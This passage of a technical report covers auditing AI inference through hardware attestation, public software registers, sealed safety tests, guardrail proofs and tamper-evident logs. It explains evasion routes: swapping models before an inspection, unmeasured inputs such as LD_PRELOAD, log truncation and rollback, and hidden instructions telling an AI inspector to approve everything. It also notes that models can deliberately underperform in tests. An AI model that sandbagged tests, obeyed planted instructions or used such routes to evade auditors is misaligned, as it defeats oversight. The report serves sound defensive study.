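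TRACES hashes the program and locks its code against changes before running it. The secure world takes control of the processor whenever the log is full, a timer runs out or the program ends. It signs a report and keeps sending it to the auditor until a signed reply arrives, and the program stays paused throughout. If the auditor finds an illegal jump, the secure world can disable or erase the program. An attacker can't avoid the report by restarting the device, because the report survives in memory and the secure world sends it before anything else runs.

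The delivery guarantee that Caulfield and colleagues describe holds against malicious software and temporary network failures, but no software can send a report through a cut cable. In that case the program never resumes. That may be the right outcome for a compromised sensor, but it could be dangerous in a device that has to keep working, such as a medical pump. They suggest a looser setting that lets the program continue until the next report is due, but this also gives an attacker more time.

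Caulfield and colleagues tested eight small programs on an Arm Cortex-M33 chip running at 110 megahertz. TRACES added between 12.5 and 268 milliseconds to each run, mostly for sending the report, and its trusted code took up 30.8 kilobytes. The delays were short, but far longer than the programs' own running times of 0.2 to 1.2 milliseconds. In a separate demonstration, the researchers attacked a sensor program that they had deliberately made vulnerable. The log contained the illegal jump, and the auditor's software triggered a remedy.

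Two later designs try to reduce the overhead. *ENOLA* (2025) attributes part of it to frequent switches into the secure world and proposes a lighter way of recording jumps on microcontrollers. Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2026), in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing*, try to reduce the time a program spends waiting for its log to be sent. Their system, CARAMEL, divides the log in two so the program can fill one half while the device sends the other. The program has to stop only if both halves are full and the auditor still hasn't replied. However, CARAMEL needs custom hardware, and it targets even simpler chips, which run at 1 to 16 megahertz.

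A language model differs greatly from any of these. TRACES runs one program at a time on a single processor core and blocks interruptions by default, whereas a phone runs many programs at once on several cores. The logs would also be very large. One of the test programs produced 12.9 kilobytes of log for 0.6 milliseconds of its original running time, or about 21 megabytes per second, on a processor far slower than a phone's.

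A control-flow log would also not show much about the model itself. A language model runs its layers in the same order whether it is writing a recipe or a threat, so the log would record nearly the same sequence of jumps for both. Control-flow attestation would make more sense for the small program around the model, where a log could show whether each answer went through the guardrail.

### Gaps between measurements

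Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device can change immediately after producing its evidence. Designers can reduce this risk by locking the software after measuring it, as TRACES does, or by repeating the check, as AttestLLM does. But a language model also keeps a cache of intermediate results from the earlier text, which changes constantly as the model writes. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that someone who can alter this cache could steer the model without touching the visible prompt. The hashes of the weights and the system prompt would stay the same, so the cache needs protected memory too.

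The gap is much wider for a device that is rarely or never online, because nobody can send it a nonce. Even when it connects, a correct nonce proves only that the device signed the statement recently, and the measurement may be older. Birkholz and colleagues mention devices that measure their software at startup, store the result securely and sign it once they have a connection. If the software has changed since startup, the newly signed measurement is out of date.

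A device could instead add the time to each statement and sign it without waiting for a nonce. This requires a clock that the holder can't set back, and many TEEs have to rely on a clock outside their protection. The device could also get a signed certificate from a Verifier while online and show it to others later. The certificate only proves what the device was running when the Verifier issued it, and the holder can change the model afterwards.

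On a network with no outside connection, an inspector can bring the nonce in person and collect the device's answer. But one visit shows only what is loaded at that moment. A holder who expects the inspector on Monday can run version B all month and load version A on Sunday night. The inspector could catch this only if the device had kept, from the start, a protected history of every model it loaded.

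### Trusting the chip maker

Every attestation depends on the chip maker, whose certificate is the auditor's only reason to believe that a signing key is inside genuine hardware. Some makers generate the key outside the chip and copy it in at the factory, where it is readable for a time. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises this process can forge evidence. If the chip generates its own key, the secret part never has to leave the chip, but the factory still has to record the right public key. An attacker who substituted their own public key could get a genuine certificate for it.

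A company checking its own phones can probably accept this risk. It is a bigger problem between governments, since a state might press a domestic chip maker to certify false keys, and its treaty partner could not tell from the signature. Bicakci suggests using TEEs from several vendors when the stakes are high. If two devices from unrelated makers must attest the same system, a forger needs to compromise both makers. Using several vendors is easier in a data centre than on a phone, which usually has one main processor.

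### A device in the holder's hands

A holder who attacks the hardware directly is the hardest opponent to defend against. SC Media reports that researchers have extracted attestation keys from server chips. Anyone with such a key can sign any hash with any nonce, and the false statement will pass every check the auditor makes.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning that its products were never meant to withstand them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD then made an exception in December 2025, when its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced updates for a different flaw that also required physical access and lay outside the threat model, the list of attacks that a product is supposed to resist.

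The makers' position is easier to defend for cloud computing, where customers mainly worry about other customers and malicious software. The cloud company can guard the building, so few people can get near the machines. With a phone or a private network, the person being audited has the hardware and can work on it for months. PAL\*M, AgenTEE, TRACES and CARAMEL also exclude physical attacks, so their guarantees don't cover that person tampering with the hardware.

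The attacks on server chips don't prove that phone chips are equally vulnerable, and some chips have defences against physical tampering. An auditor can also limit the damage from a stolen key. Birkholz and colleagues describe Verifiers that keep a list of individual devices' keys instead of trusting every device a manufacturer has certified. A key stolen from an unlisted device is then useless, and an attacker with a key from a listed device can impersonate only that device. This protects the auditor against outsiders, but not against a holder who has extracted the key from the device under audit.

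## Linking an attested model to published code, safety tests and guardrails

Suppose the phone in the earlier example passes its check. It reports the hash 7c41, and the auditor concludes that it is running version A of the model. An unsafe model also has a hash, so the auditor can draw conclusions about safety from 7c41 only after someone has examined the software behind it and published the findings in a form that others can check.

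### A public register of approved software

The largest systems with such a register run on servers. When a request is too demanding for a phone's own model, the phone can send it to a data centre. Apple, Google and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have each built servers for these requests and promise that the servers keep no record of what users send. Auditing these servers is much the same problem as auditing on-device inference, except that the company holds the machine and the user's phone checks it.

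Apple introduced its version in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the servers delete a user's data once they have answered, and that they have no general-purpose logging and no remote login for staff. Outsiders usually can't check a promise like this. Apple's solution relies on an append-only public log, a list to which the company can add entries but from which it can't remove any without detection:

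1. Apple builds a new version of the server software and enters its measurements in the log.
2. A phone with a request receives a list of available servers. Each server has a certificate for its hardware and a signed measurement of its software.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match an entry in the log can read it.
4. One of these servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

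Apple also publishes the software, along with tools for running it on a Mac, so that researchers can look for hidden logging. It allows itself up to 90 days to publish each build, so phones may trust a build for weeks before outsiders can inspect it. The public log therefore can't stop Apple from releasing a build that spies on users, but it would preserve the evidence. The log also makes it hard to prepare a special build for one person, because phones reject any build that isn't listed there.

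Users still have to trust the hardware, which Apple designs. The company takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors later checks. Apple also had the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine its statement about the controls over server setup in the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where the servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only list that covers every machine in this fleet. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors, much as Bicakci recommends for high-stakes systems. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

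Google's system, Private AI Compute, has a less open register. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes the hash of each server program before the program handles any requests. With only the hash, outsiders can tell that a program has changed, but not what changed in it.

The phone also relies on Google to check the servers' attestations. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review for the security firm NCC Group, describes the process. The phone encrypts its request with a public key that Google built into the phone's software. Google's key store helps a server decrypt the request only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The reviewers concluded that this protects users well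 against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data if it decided to. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Both companies designed these registers to protect privacy, and a correctly registered server could still run a model that gives dangerous advice. In Google's system, one group of attested servers acts as a guardrail by checking each answer against the company's policies before the phone receives it. But a user can't tell from the register how well this guardrail works.

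### Inputs that nobody measured

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. To summarise messages for a user, however, a language model has to read them, so the app sends them to a TEE in a data centre. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), nobody else can read them there, including Meta, and the app first checks the TEE's measurements against a register that a third party keeps. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) identifies the third party as Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, so Meta can't rewrite the register on its own. Cloudflare also records hashes of the prompts that Meta gives the model.

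Meta commissioned audits of the system from two security firms. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 49 vulnerabilities in total, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of its 28 as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational. In April 2026 the firm explained the most instructive ones in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Two of them would have let an attacker compromise the system while its attestation remained valid.

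One flaw involved environment variables, which are short settings that a program reads when it starts. WhatsApp's servers loaded them from a file after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have set a variable called LD_PRELOAD, which makes a program load extra code, and used that code to copy every message to another machine without changing the measurement. Meta now allows only safe characters in these settings and rejects dangerous variables.

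The other involved ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables from outside the TEE, and the measurement did not cover them. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to describe a fictitious device with permission to read and write protected memory. The operating system would have granted the device access, exposing messages and encryption keys. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

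Trail of Bits also found errors in how the app checked attestations. The server's report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its report and keys and used them to impersonate a genuine server indefinitely. Each report now includes a nonce, a random number from the user's connection. The app had also relied on the firmware to report which security updates it had. Compromised firmware could report this falsely, so the app now reads the update level from a certificate signed by AMD.

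Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It did not fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in the published audit.

Outsiders still have difficulty checking the software themselves. To link a registered hash to readable source code, a researcher has to compile the code and get a bit-for-bit identical file. According to Trail of Bits, Meta has made progress on this, but full reproducibility remains a challenge. Researchers who can't reproduce the file have to analyse the compiled software, which is slower and makes it easier to miss something.

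Trail of Bits attributes these problems to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to TEEs in general, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. An AI app on a phone could also have many unmeasured inputs, such as a file of blocked terms or a setting that turns the filter off. An auditor should therefore ask both what the measurement covers and what the software reads afterwards.

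### A safety test inside sealed hardware

A register lets experts read the code around a model, but nobody can read billions of weights and work out how the model will behave. They have to test it. Developers often refuse to hand over their weights, while auditors want to keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a TEE that neither side can look into:

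1. The TEE starts from a public software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. It signs a statement containing its measurement and its public key.
2. The developer checks this statement, encrypts the model with the help of the public key and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
3. The TEE decrypts both and hashes them. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents malicious code in the model or the test from tampering with the result.
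4. The test program produces a single overall score. The TEE signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test, publishes the signed statement in a public log and shuts down.

The model and the questions never leave the TEE unencrypted. The developer also can't secretly rerun the test until the score improves, because each new TEE has new keys and the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for every run.

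When the model is later used, a second TEE fetches the published score, loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. It then signs each answer together with the question, the model's hash and the score. A user who gets a harmful answer can show a regulator this signed record as proof that a model with a good score produced it, even though the server keeps no log. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use similar evidence in court after an accident to show that the car was running an audited model.

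The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEEs. They ran it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum has news articles to summarize, and ToxicChat has real user messages, including some attempts to get around a model's safety training. For comparison, they ran the same model at 16 bits on a GPU without a TEE.

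| | 4-bit model in the TEE | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Compression probably explains most of the loss in accuracy, because the 4-bit model scored about the same outside the TEE. The toxicity rates correspond to 12 and 13 answers out of 500, a difference far too small to show that either version is safer.

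The test cost about 48 times as much per token as on the GPU. Most of that comes from using an ordinary processor, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU even without a TEE. At the measured speed, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, which is tolerable for a test that needs to run only once per model version, but not for a chatbot. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with TEE-capable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one.

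Having to test a small, compressed model is a drawback for a cloud service, which may deploy a larger version. It matters much less for phones, because the developer can submit the same 4-bit file that it ships, and the hash in the test result will then match the hash that the phone reports.

As with any attestation, everyone has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. Repeating the test on several makers' hardware would make forgery harder, but each additional machine would hold the secret weights and questions, and a flaw in any machine could expose both.

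### An AI inspector for secret material

An auditor may want to know things that a numerical score can't show, such as whether a company's secret code does what its documentation claims, or whether the program calls the safety filter before every answer. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) proposes putting an AI agent in a TEE to read the material and answer an outsider's questions. The agent may reply only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

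The owner of the material first hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so swapping a file during the inspection would be detected. The agent then searches and reads the files. Both sides add each request and response to a running hash and sign it. At the end, the outsider receives the verdicts and a signature that ties them to the transcript of requests and responses, but can't read the transcript unless the owner allows it.

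Short answers can still reveal secrets, because someone could ask for a password one binary digit at a time. The owner therefore limits the number of questions. With *K* questions and four possible replies, the leak is at most:

*K* × log₂ 4 = 2*K* bits

The suggested limit of 40 questions gives 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit encryption key. Four sessions would in principle be enough, so the owner also has to limit the number of sessions.

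Rowstron tested the system on the public code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. A second agent broke each of five broad questions into simpler ones for the inspector, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each inspection took about 20 to 90 minutes.

The system was good at comparing code with a paper. For example, it detected that one repository lacked all the main components it was supposed to contain, and that another lacked the operating system changes that its paper described. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system reported for all 21 repositories that the code didn't match the paper and hadn't produced its results.

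The other three questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should not depend on the paper, but 18 of 63 changed when Rowstron supplied the wrong paper. That is a high rate for an audit, especially since many of the changes concerned cryptography. Rowstron considers these cases borderline and suggests asking for probabilities instead of one-word answers.

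As a further check, a coding tool with full access to the files answered the same 105 questions, and its answers differed from 11 of the verdicts. In one case, the inspector had reported insecure home-made cryptography, but the tool found only a standard library, used correctly. Both the inspector and the tool used Gemini, so this check may have missed mistakes that they shared.

The prototype doesn't yet keep the material secret. The test computer had no suitable TEE, so Rowstron simulated one, and the inspector sent what it read to Google's servers because smaller models that fit in a TEE were less capable. The owner can also hide instructions in the files telling the inspector to approve everything, which Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent. The signed transcript would preserve the hidden text as evidence, which could deter a company that fears a lawsuit but would be less of a deterrent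 to a government that never intends to open its files.

An auditor would also have to confirm that the device runs the inspected code. The inspector reads source code, but a phone reports the hash of compiled software. Someone trustworthy has to compile the inspected code and publish the resulting hash, which again requires reproducible builds.

### Proof that a guardrail checked an answer

An answer may have bypassed a guardrail even if an auditor knows that the guardrail is installed and what its code does. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who advertises a guardrail for an AI agent but skips or secretly weakens it. The user can't inspect the agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

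Their solution is a public program, called a wrapper, that contains the guardrail and runs in a TEE. The hardware measures the wrapper when it starts. Only then does the wrapper load the developer's secret agent, which stays out of the measurement. All of the agent's requests to a language model have to pass through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to inputs, outputs and the agent's use of tools. For a question *x* and an answer *r*, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement *m* together with:

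*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The user computes the expected *m* from the public code, hashes the question and answer, and checks both values and the signature. If everything matches, this wrapper produced this answer to this question.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered the guardrail's code ten times, the signed statement 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the check detected every change. Running in the TEE made the agent's answers and the guardrails 25% to 38% slower. Signing a statement took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the TEE has to keep the whole system in memory.

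The proof guarantees only that the guardrail ran. One of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, Llama Guard 3, is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On their sample from ToxicChat, it caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A dishonest developer can also download the public guardrail and practise against it until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety, and recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and considers good practice.

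The agent is also a risk, because nobody measures it. If the wrapper has a flaw, the agent could run its own commands inside the TEE and avoid the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only text instructions, which the TEE can't execute as a program.

Two shortcuts in the prototype would also need fixing. In the version for chat services, the signed hash covers only the answer, so someone could present a genuine answer as the reply to a different question. Llama Guard ran on an outside company's server, so the attestation showed that the wrapper was programmed to call it, but not which weights the server used. On a phone without a connection, the guardrail would have to run locally, and the phone would have to measure its weights as well as its code.

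Device holders can also run an unfiltered copy of the model elsewhere. That copy produces no proofs, but nobody will notice unless the recipient of an answer expects a proof. A hospital could require one with every AI-written report, but the victim of a fraudulent message has no reason to ask for one.

### From the test to the phone

An auditor could combine these methods to trace version A from the test to a single answer:

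1. A sealed test signs the statement that model 7c41 gave toxic answers to 2.4% of a set of prompts.
2. The developer enters 7c41 in a public register, together with the hashes of the guardrail, the system prompt and the program that runs them. Experts inspect the code.
3. The phone attests that it has loaded 7c41 and the other registered parts, and includes the auditor's nonce.
4. For an important answer, the phone also signs a hash of the question and answer to show that the guardrail checked them.

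Researchers and companies have built each of these steps on servers or in cloud TEEs, but they have not yet built the whole sequence on a phone. A complete sequence could still fail even if every signature is valid.

An adapter can change a model's behavior without changing the hash of its original weights. Suppose the developer tests a model in March and in May releases an adapter that makes it friendlier and, by accident, more willing to help with fraud. The March score still appears to apply because the hash still matches. The auditor should therefore accept the score only for the exact combination of weights and adapters that the developer submitted for testing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a TEE could also attest further training, much as PAL\*M does, but the developer would still need to test the new model.

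Changing the system prompt causes the same problem, even if the weights stay the same. In the ToxicChat test, the system prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant and respond to the user's message. An app might instead tell it to play a rude character who never refuses. The test score would then be weak evidence of how that app behaves, even with the same model file. Meta's practice of registering prompt hashes would expose such a change if the phone measures the prompt it uses. But the hash changes whenever an app inserts a different date or user name into its system prompt, so the developer would have to register the fixed part separately and limit what the app can insert.

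The test may also miss important behaviour. A model could behave well on 500 short messages and badly in a long conversation or another language. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform in tests. A TEE protects the test from outside interference, but it can't ensure that the model behaves the same way in daily use. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model to do well on them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging their quality.

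Finally, a score can become outdated. The March signature remains valid even if someone discovers a new way around version A's safety training in June. The register therefore needs a way to withdraw approval, such as a later entry that marks 7c41 as unsafe. An auditor with an internet connection can check the register for such an entry before accepting the phone's report. On a closed network, the inspector has to bring a current copy of the register.

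## Records kept on the device and collected later

Attestation describes a device at the moment someone checks it. To learn what the device did between checks, an auditor needs a record of its activity. Without a central log, the device has to keep that record itself until someone collects it. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and European law will soon make it a practical one for many companies.

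### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Three of its articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people notice dangerous situations, detect major changes to the system and monitor how it works in use.
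- Article 19 tells the provider, usually the developer, to keep these logs for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) gives the same duty to the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system professionally.

Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs under their own control. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic device that never connects to the internet. The manufacturer must build in the logging, but the log stays with the hospital, so the hospital must keep it. Article 21 lets a regulator request logs from the manufacturer, but only those under the manufacturer's control, so the regulator would have to go to the hospital for this one. Someone who uses AI privately at home doesn't count as a deployer, so if the log never leaves that person's device, nobody has to keep it.

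The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, even though the deployer who keeps them may be under investigation.

Much of the AI described in this report's first section falls outside these rules. Phone features that summarise text or suggest replies are generally not high-risk. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this probably exempts the systems on many of the closed networks that outsiders would most like to audit.

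The logging rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and biometrics. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

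Some devices will be exempt from the logging requirement for much longer. Cuatrecasas explains that a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. A scanner launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without a compliant log. Orrick, another law firm, mentions a final deadline of 2 August 2030 in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but only for systems intended for public authorities.

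### Chaining the entries together

In 1997, Bellare and Yee set out the basic protection for a log on an untrusted machine. Schneier and Kelsey described a similar system in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). It was for devices that only occasionally contact a trusted computer, such as an electronic wallet that a bank inspects now and then. They wanted to stop someone who captures the device from secretly rewriting earlier log entries.

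Each entry in the log carries a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it. If *D*ⱼ is the content of entry *j*, its chain hash is:

*Y*ⱼ = Hash(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, *D*ⱼ)

Changing an old entry changes its hash and therefore every later hash in the chain. But the formula is public, so an intruder could alter an entry and recalculate everything after it. The device therefore adds a tag that depends on a secret key *A*ⱼ:

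*Z*ⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ)

MAC stands for message authentication code. It works much like a digital signature, except that the same secret key both makes and checks it. The device shares its first key with the auditor's computer when the log begins. After each entry, it replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

*A*ⱼ₊₁ = Hash(*A*ⱼ)

Nobody can run a hash backwards, so a thief who finds the fifth key can't work out the fourth. The auditor has the first key and can calculate all the others.

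Suppose a phone makes these four entries in a day. Model 7c41 is approved and model e09b is not.

| Entry | Time | Content | Chain hash | Key used, then erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:05 | model 7c41, filter on | 3fa2 | *A*₁ |
| 2 | 10:40 | model 7c41, filter off | b81d | *A*₂ |
| 3 | 14:15 | model e09b, filter off | 52c7 | *A*₃ |
| 4 | 14:20 | model e09b, filter off | 0d9e | *A*₄ |

An intruder takes over the phone at 15:00 and finds only *A*₅. The intruder changes "filter off" to "filter on" in entry 2. This changes the entry's hash from b81d to 66f0, so entries 3 and 4 no longer match the chain. The intruder can recalculate the chain, but can't make new tags for entries 2 to 4 because their keys are gone. The auditor can detect the change by calculating *A*₂ and checking the tag on entry 2.

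But the auditor has to check every tag. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), found a weakness in the way Schneier and Kelsey let an inspector check a log still on the device. The inspector goes through the whole chain of hashes but has the trusted computer verify only the last tag. An intruder with *A*₅ could rewrite entry 2, recalculate the chain and add a fifth entry with a valid tag, and the log would pass. The trusted computer would discover the fraud from the old tags on entries 2 to 4, but only when it received the complete log and checked each tag.

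Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no such log can stop an intruder who controls the device from recording whatever they want. Cryptography also can't prevent anyone from deleting entries; it can only help the auditor notice. And the scheme assumes that the device could be trusted when the log began. A dishonest holder who copied *A*₁ at the start could calculate every later key and rewrite the whole log, so an auditor who distrusts the holder needs the keys kept inside a TEE.

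### Cutting off the end

Suppose the intruder leaves entries 1 and 2 alone and deletes entries 3 and 4, which record the unapproved model. The remaining chain is intact and both tags are valid, so to the auditor the phone appears to have answered two questions in the morning and then gone unused. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because an intruder wants to remove the most recent entries, which record the events just before the break-in.

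The intruder also has to keep the phone from making any more entries. The next one would carry a tag made with *A*₅, but the auditor would expect *A*₃ for the third entry and notice the gap. If the phone were required to make an entry every hour, a long silence would therefore be suspicious. Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes a device's resources, but 24 extra entries a day would be trivial for a phone that can run a language model. However, a phone also stops making entries when it is switched off, so a silence wouldn't prove tampering.

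Schneier and Kelsey's own solution is for the device to close the log by writing a final entry and erasing its key. Anyone who later removes the end of the log then also removes the final entry. This works for a log that covers a fixed period, such as one meeting, but it doesn't protect a log that is still open.

In Ma and Tsudik's scheme, the device instead merges each new tag into a single combined tag and erases the separate one. After entry 4, the phone has one tag that covers all four entries. An intruder who deletes the last two would need the combined tag for the first two to hide the deletion, but the phone overwrote that tag at 14:15. Combining the tags also saves space. The older scheme adds 64 bytes to each entry for the hash and the tag, which is a burden for very small devices such as medical implants.

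A device holder can also hide activity by restoring an old copy of the phone's storage, which engineers call a rollback. For example, the holder could copy the entire storage at 10:41, including the log, the combined tag and the current key, run the unapproved model all afternoon, and then restore the copy. Every check would succeed because the restored log is genuine, though out of date. To detect the rollback, the auditor needs evidence of the afternoon's activity that the holder can't reset, such as a hardware counter or a record kept elsewhere.

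### Counters and outside anchors

A hardware counter can only go up, and it keeps its value when the device restarts or someone restores its storage. The device raises the counter by one with each log entry. At the inspection, the auditor sends a nonce, and the hardware signs it together with the counter's current value. If the counter is at four and the log contains two entries, two are missing.

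An outside anchor is a copy of the log's latest hash in a place that the holder can't change. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) proposes one for sensors and similar devices. The system builds a Merkle tree by hashing every entry, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The device sends the root to a security chip or a remote store. If the anchor also holds the number of entries, a shortened log no longer matches the anchor.

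The tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the rest, using about 14 hashes for a log of 10,000 entries. Yağız and colleagues tested the system on a workstation with artificial sensor logs. It processed more than 130,000 entries per second with less than 5 megabytes of memory and detected every altered entry. A small device would be slower. An anchor protects only the entries made before it. If a phone anchors its log every Sunday night, the holder can still delete everything recorded since the last Sunday.

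Devices on an isolated network can anchor one another's logs. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's system, each device sends its latest hash to others, which write it into their own logs. Someone who wants to shorten one log then has to alter several. This protects well against an intruder who has taken over one machine on a network of 50, but not against an owner who controls all 50. Schneier and Kelsey also describe how to start a log without a network, using disks sent by courier or about 22 digits read over the telephone. An inspector could collect the latest hash by the same methods.

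Recent AI tools don't always have such an anchor. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) describe a filter for AI assistants that watch a user's shared screen. The filter's audit list is a hash chain. They acknowledge that the chain reveals changes to the entries it still holds but can't show whether any are missing from the end.

### An early model: logging the microphone

The nearest thing to a full system of this kind for phones predates today's chatbots. Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Ditio*, consider the host of a confidential meeting who wants proof that nobody's phone was recording. Their system works as follows:

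1. Before the meeting, the phone's secure world contacts a server that both the host and the guest trust. It proves its identity, sets its clock and agrees on a secret key.
2. During the meeting, a hypervisor intercepts the operating system's access to the camera's and microphone's registers, the memory locations that software uses to control them. It notes each access with the time.
3. When a batch of notes is full, the secure world numbers it with a hardware counter, encrypts it and adds an authentication tag. The ordinary operating system stores the file but can't read it or alter it undetected.
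4. After the meeting, the guest hands over the files. The auditor asks the server to decrypt them and runs a query, such as whether the camera was on between two and three o'clock.

The log files must be numbered from one without gaps, and the last must record the end of logging, so that an auditor can detect truncation. If someone cuts the power, the phone loses any log entries it hasn't yet saved. The next file then records a startup with no shutdown before it, so the auditor can also tell that something is wrong.

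Mirzamohammadi and colleagues used the camera of a Nexus 5 phone during a forbidden period, and the query tool detected it. Logging produced 16 kilobytes of data per minute for the camera and 8 for the microphone. The camera log was this small because a single register shows whether that camera is on. Logging every register in the same block of memory produced 84 megabytes per minute. Logging increased power consumption by up to 17% while the camera was in constant use.

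The phone version was weaker than the design. Only the manufacturer can program a commercial phone's hypervisor and secure world, so the researchers put their logger in the phone's operating system, which the auditor then has to trust. They built the full version on a development board, but the board's counter was stuck at 31, so they had to simulate a counter. An outsider who wanted to log AI use today would likewise need the phone's maker to install the logger.

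Ditio can't stop a guest from deleting the files or refusing to hand them over. The host has to treat missing files as a violation, which works only if the host can impose a penalty. Ditio also can't detect a second phone hidden in a pocket.

The same approach could probably record the use of a phone's NPU, which software also controls through registers. Such a log would show when the chip was busy, whichever model was using it, while a log kept by the approved AI app misses every other model on the phone. However, the NPU log would not identify the model, and a model running on the main processor would leave no entry.

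### A certificate for every answer

Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose a signed record of each inference on personal computers and office workstations. They argue that an ordinary server log proves little to outsiders because the organisation that produces it can also change it. Their certificate contains:

- the time, to the millisecond;
- hashes of the question and the answer;
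- the hash of the model's published list of weight files;
- an identifier for the device;
- the compression level of the model and the version of the software that ran it.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern PCs, signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. The computer adds the resulting certificate to a hash chain. An auditor who later receives an answer and its certificate checks that the TPM is genuine, its signature is valid, and its measurements match an approved operating system. The auditor also checks that the model's hash matches the one the developer published and that the hash of the answer matches the text.

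The certificate is only as reliable as the software that prepares it. The TPM signs whatever record it receives and can't verify that the named model wrote the answer. The measurements are meant to rule out a false record by showing that the computer started an approved system, but an attacker may have compromised that system since then. The certificate also leaves out the guardrail, the system prompt and any adapters, so an answer from the right model with its guardrail switched off would pass all five checks. It contains no counter value either, so the holder could remove records from the end of the chain undetected.

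Vinjam and Narukulla present a design but report no tests of the certificates. Patent applications cover several parts of their wider architecture, which may discourage others from adopting it. Their retention periods are at least one year for a small team's workstation and seven years for a department's, well beyond the AI Act's six months.

### Making sure the record survives

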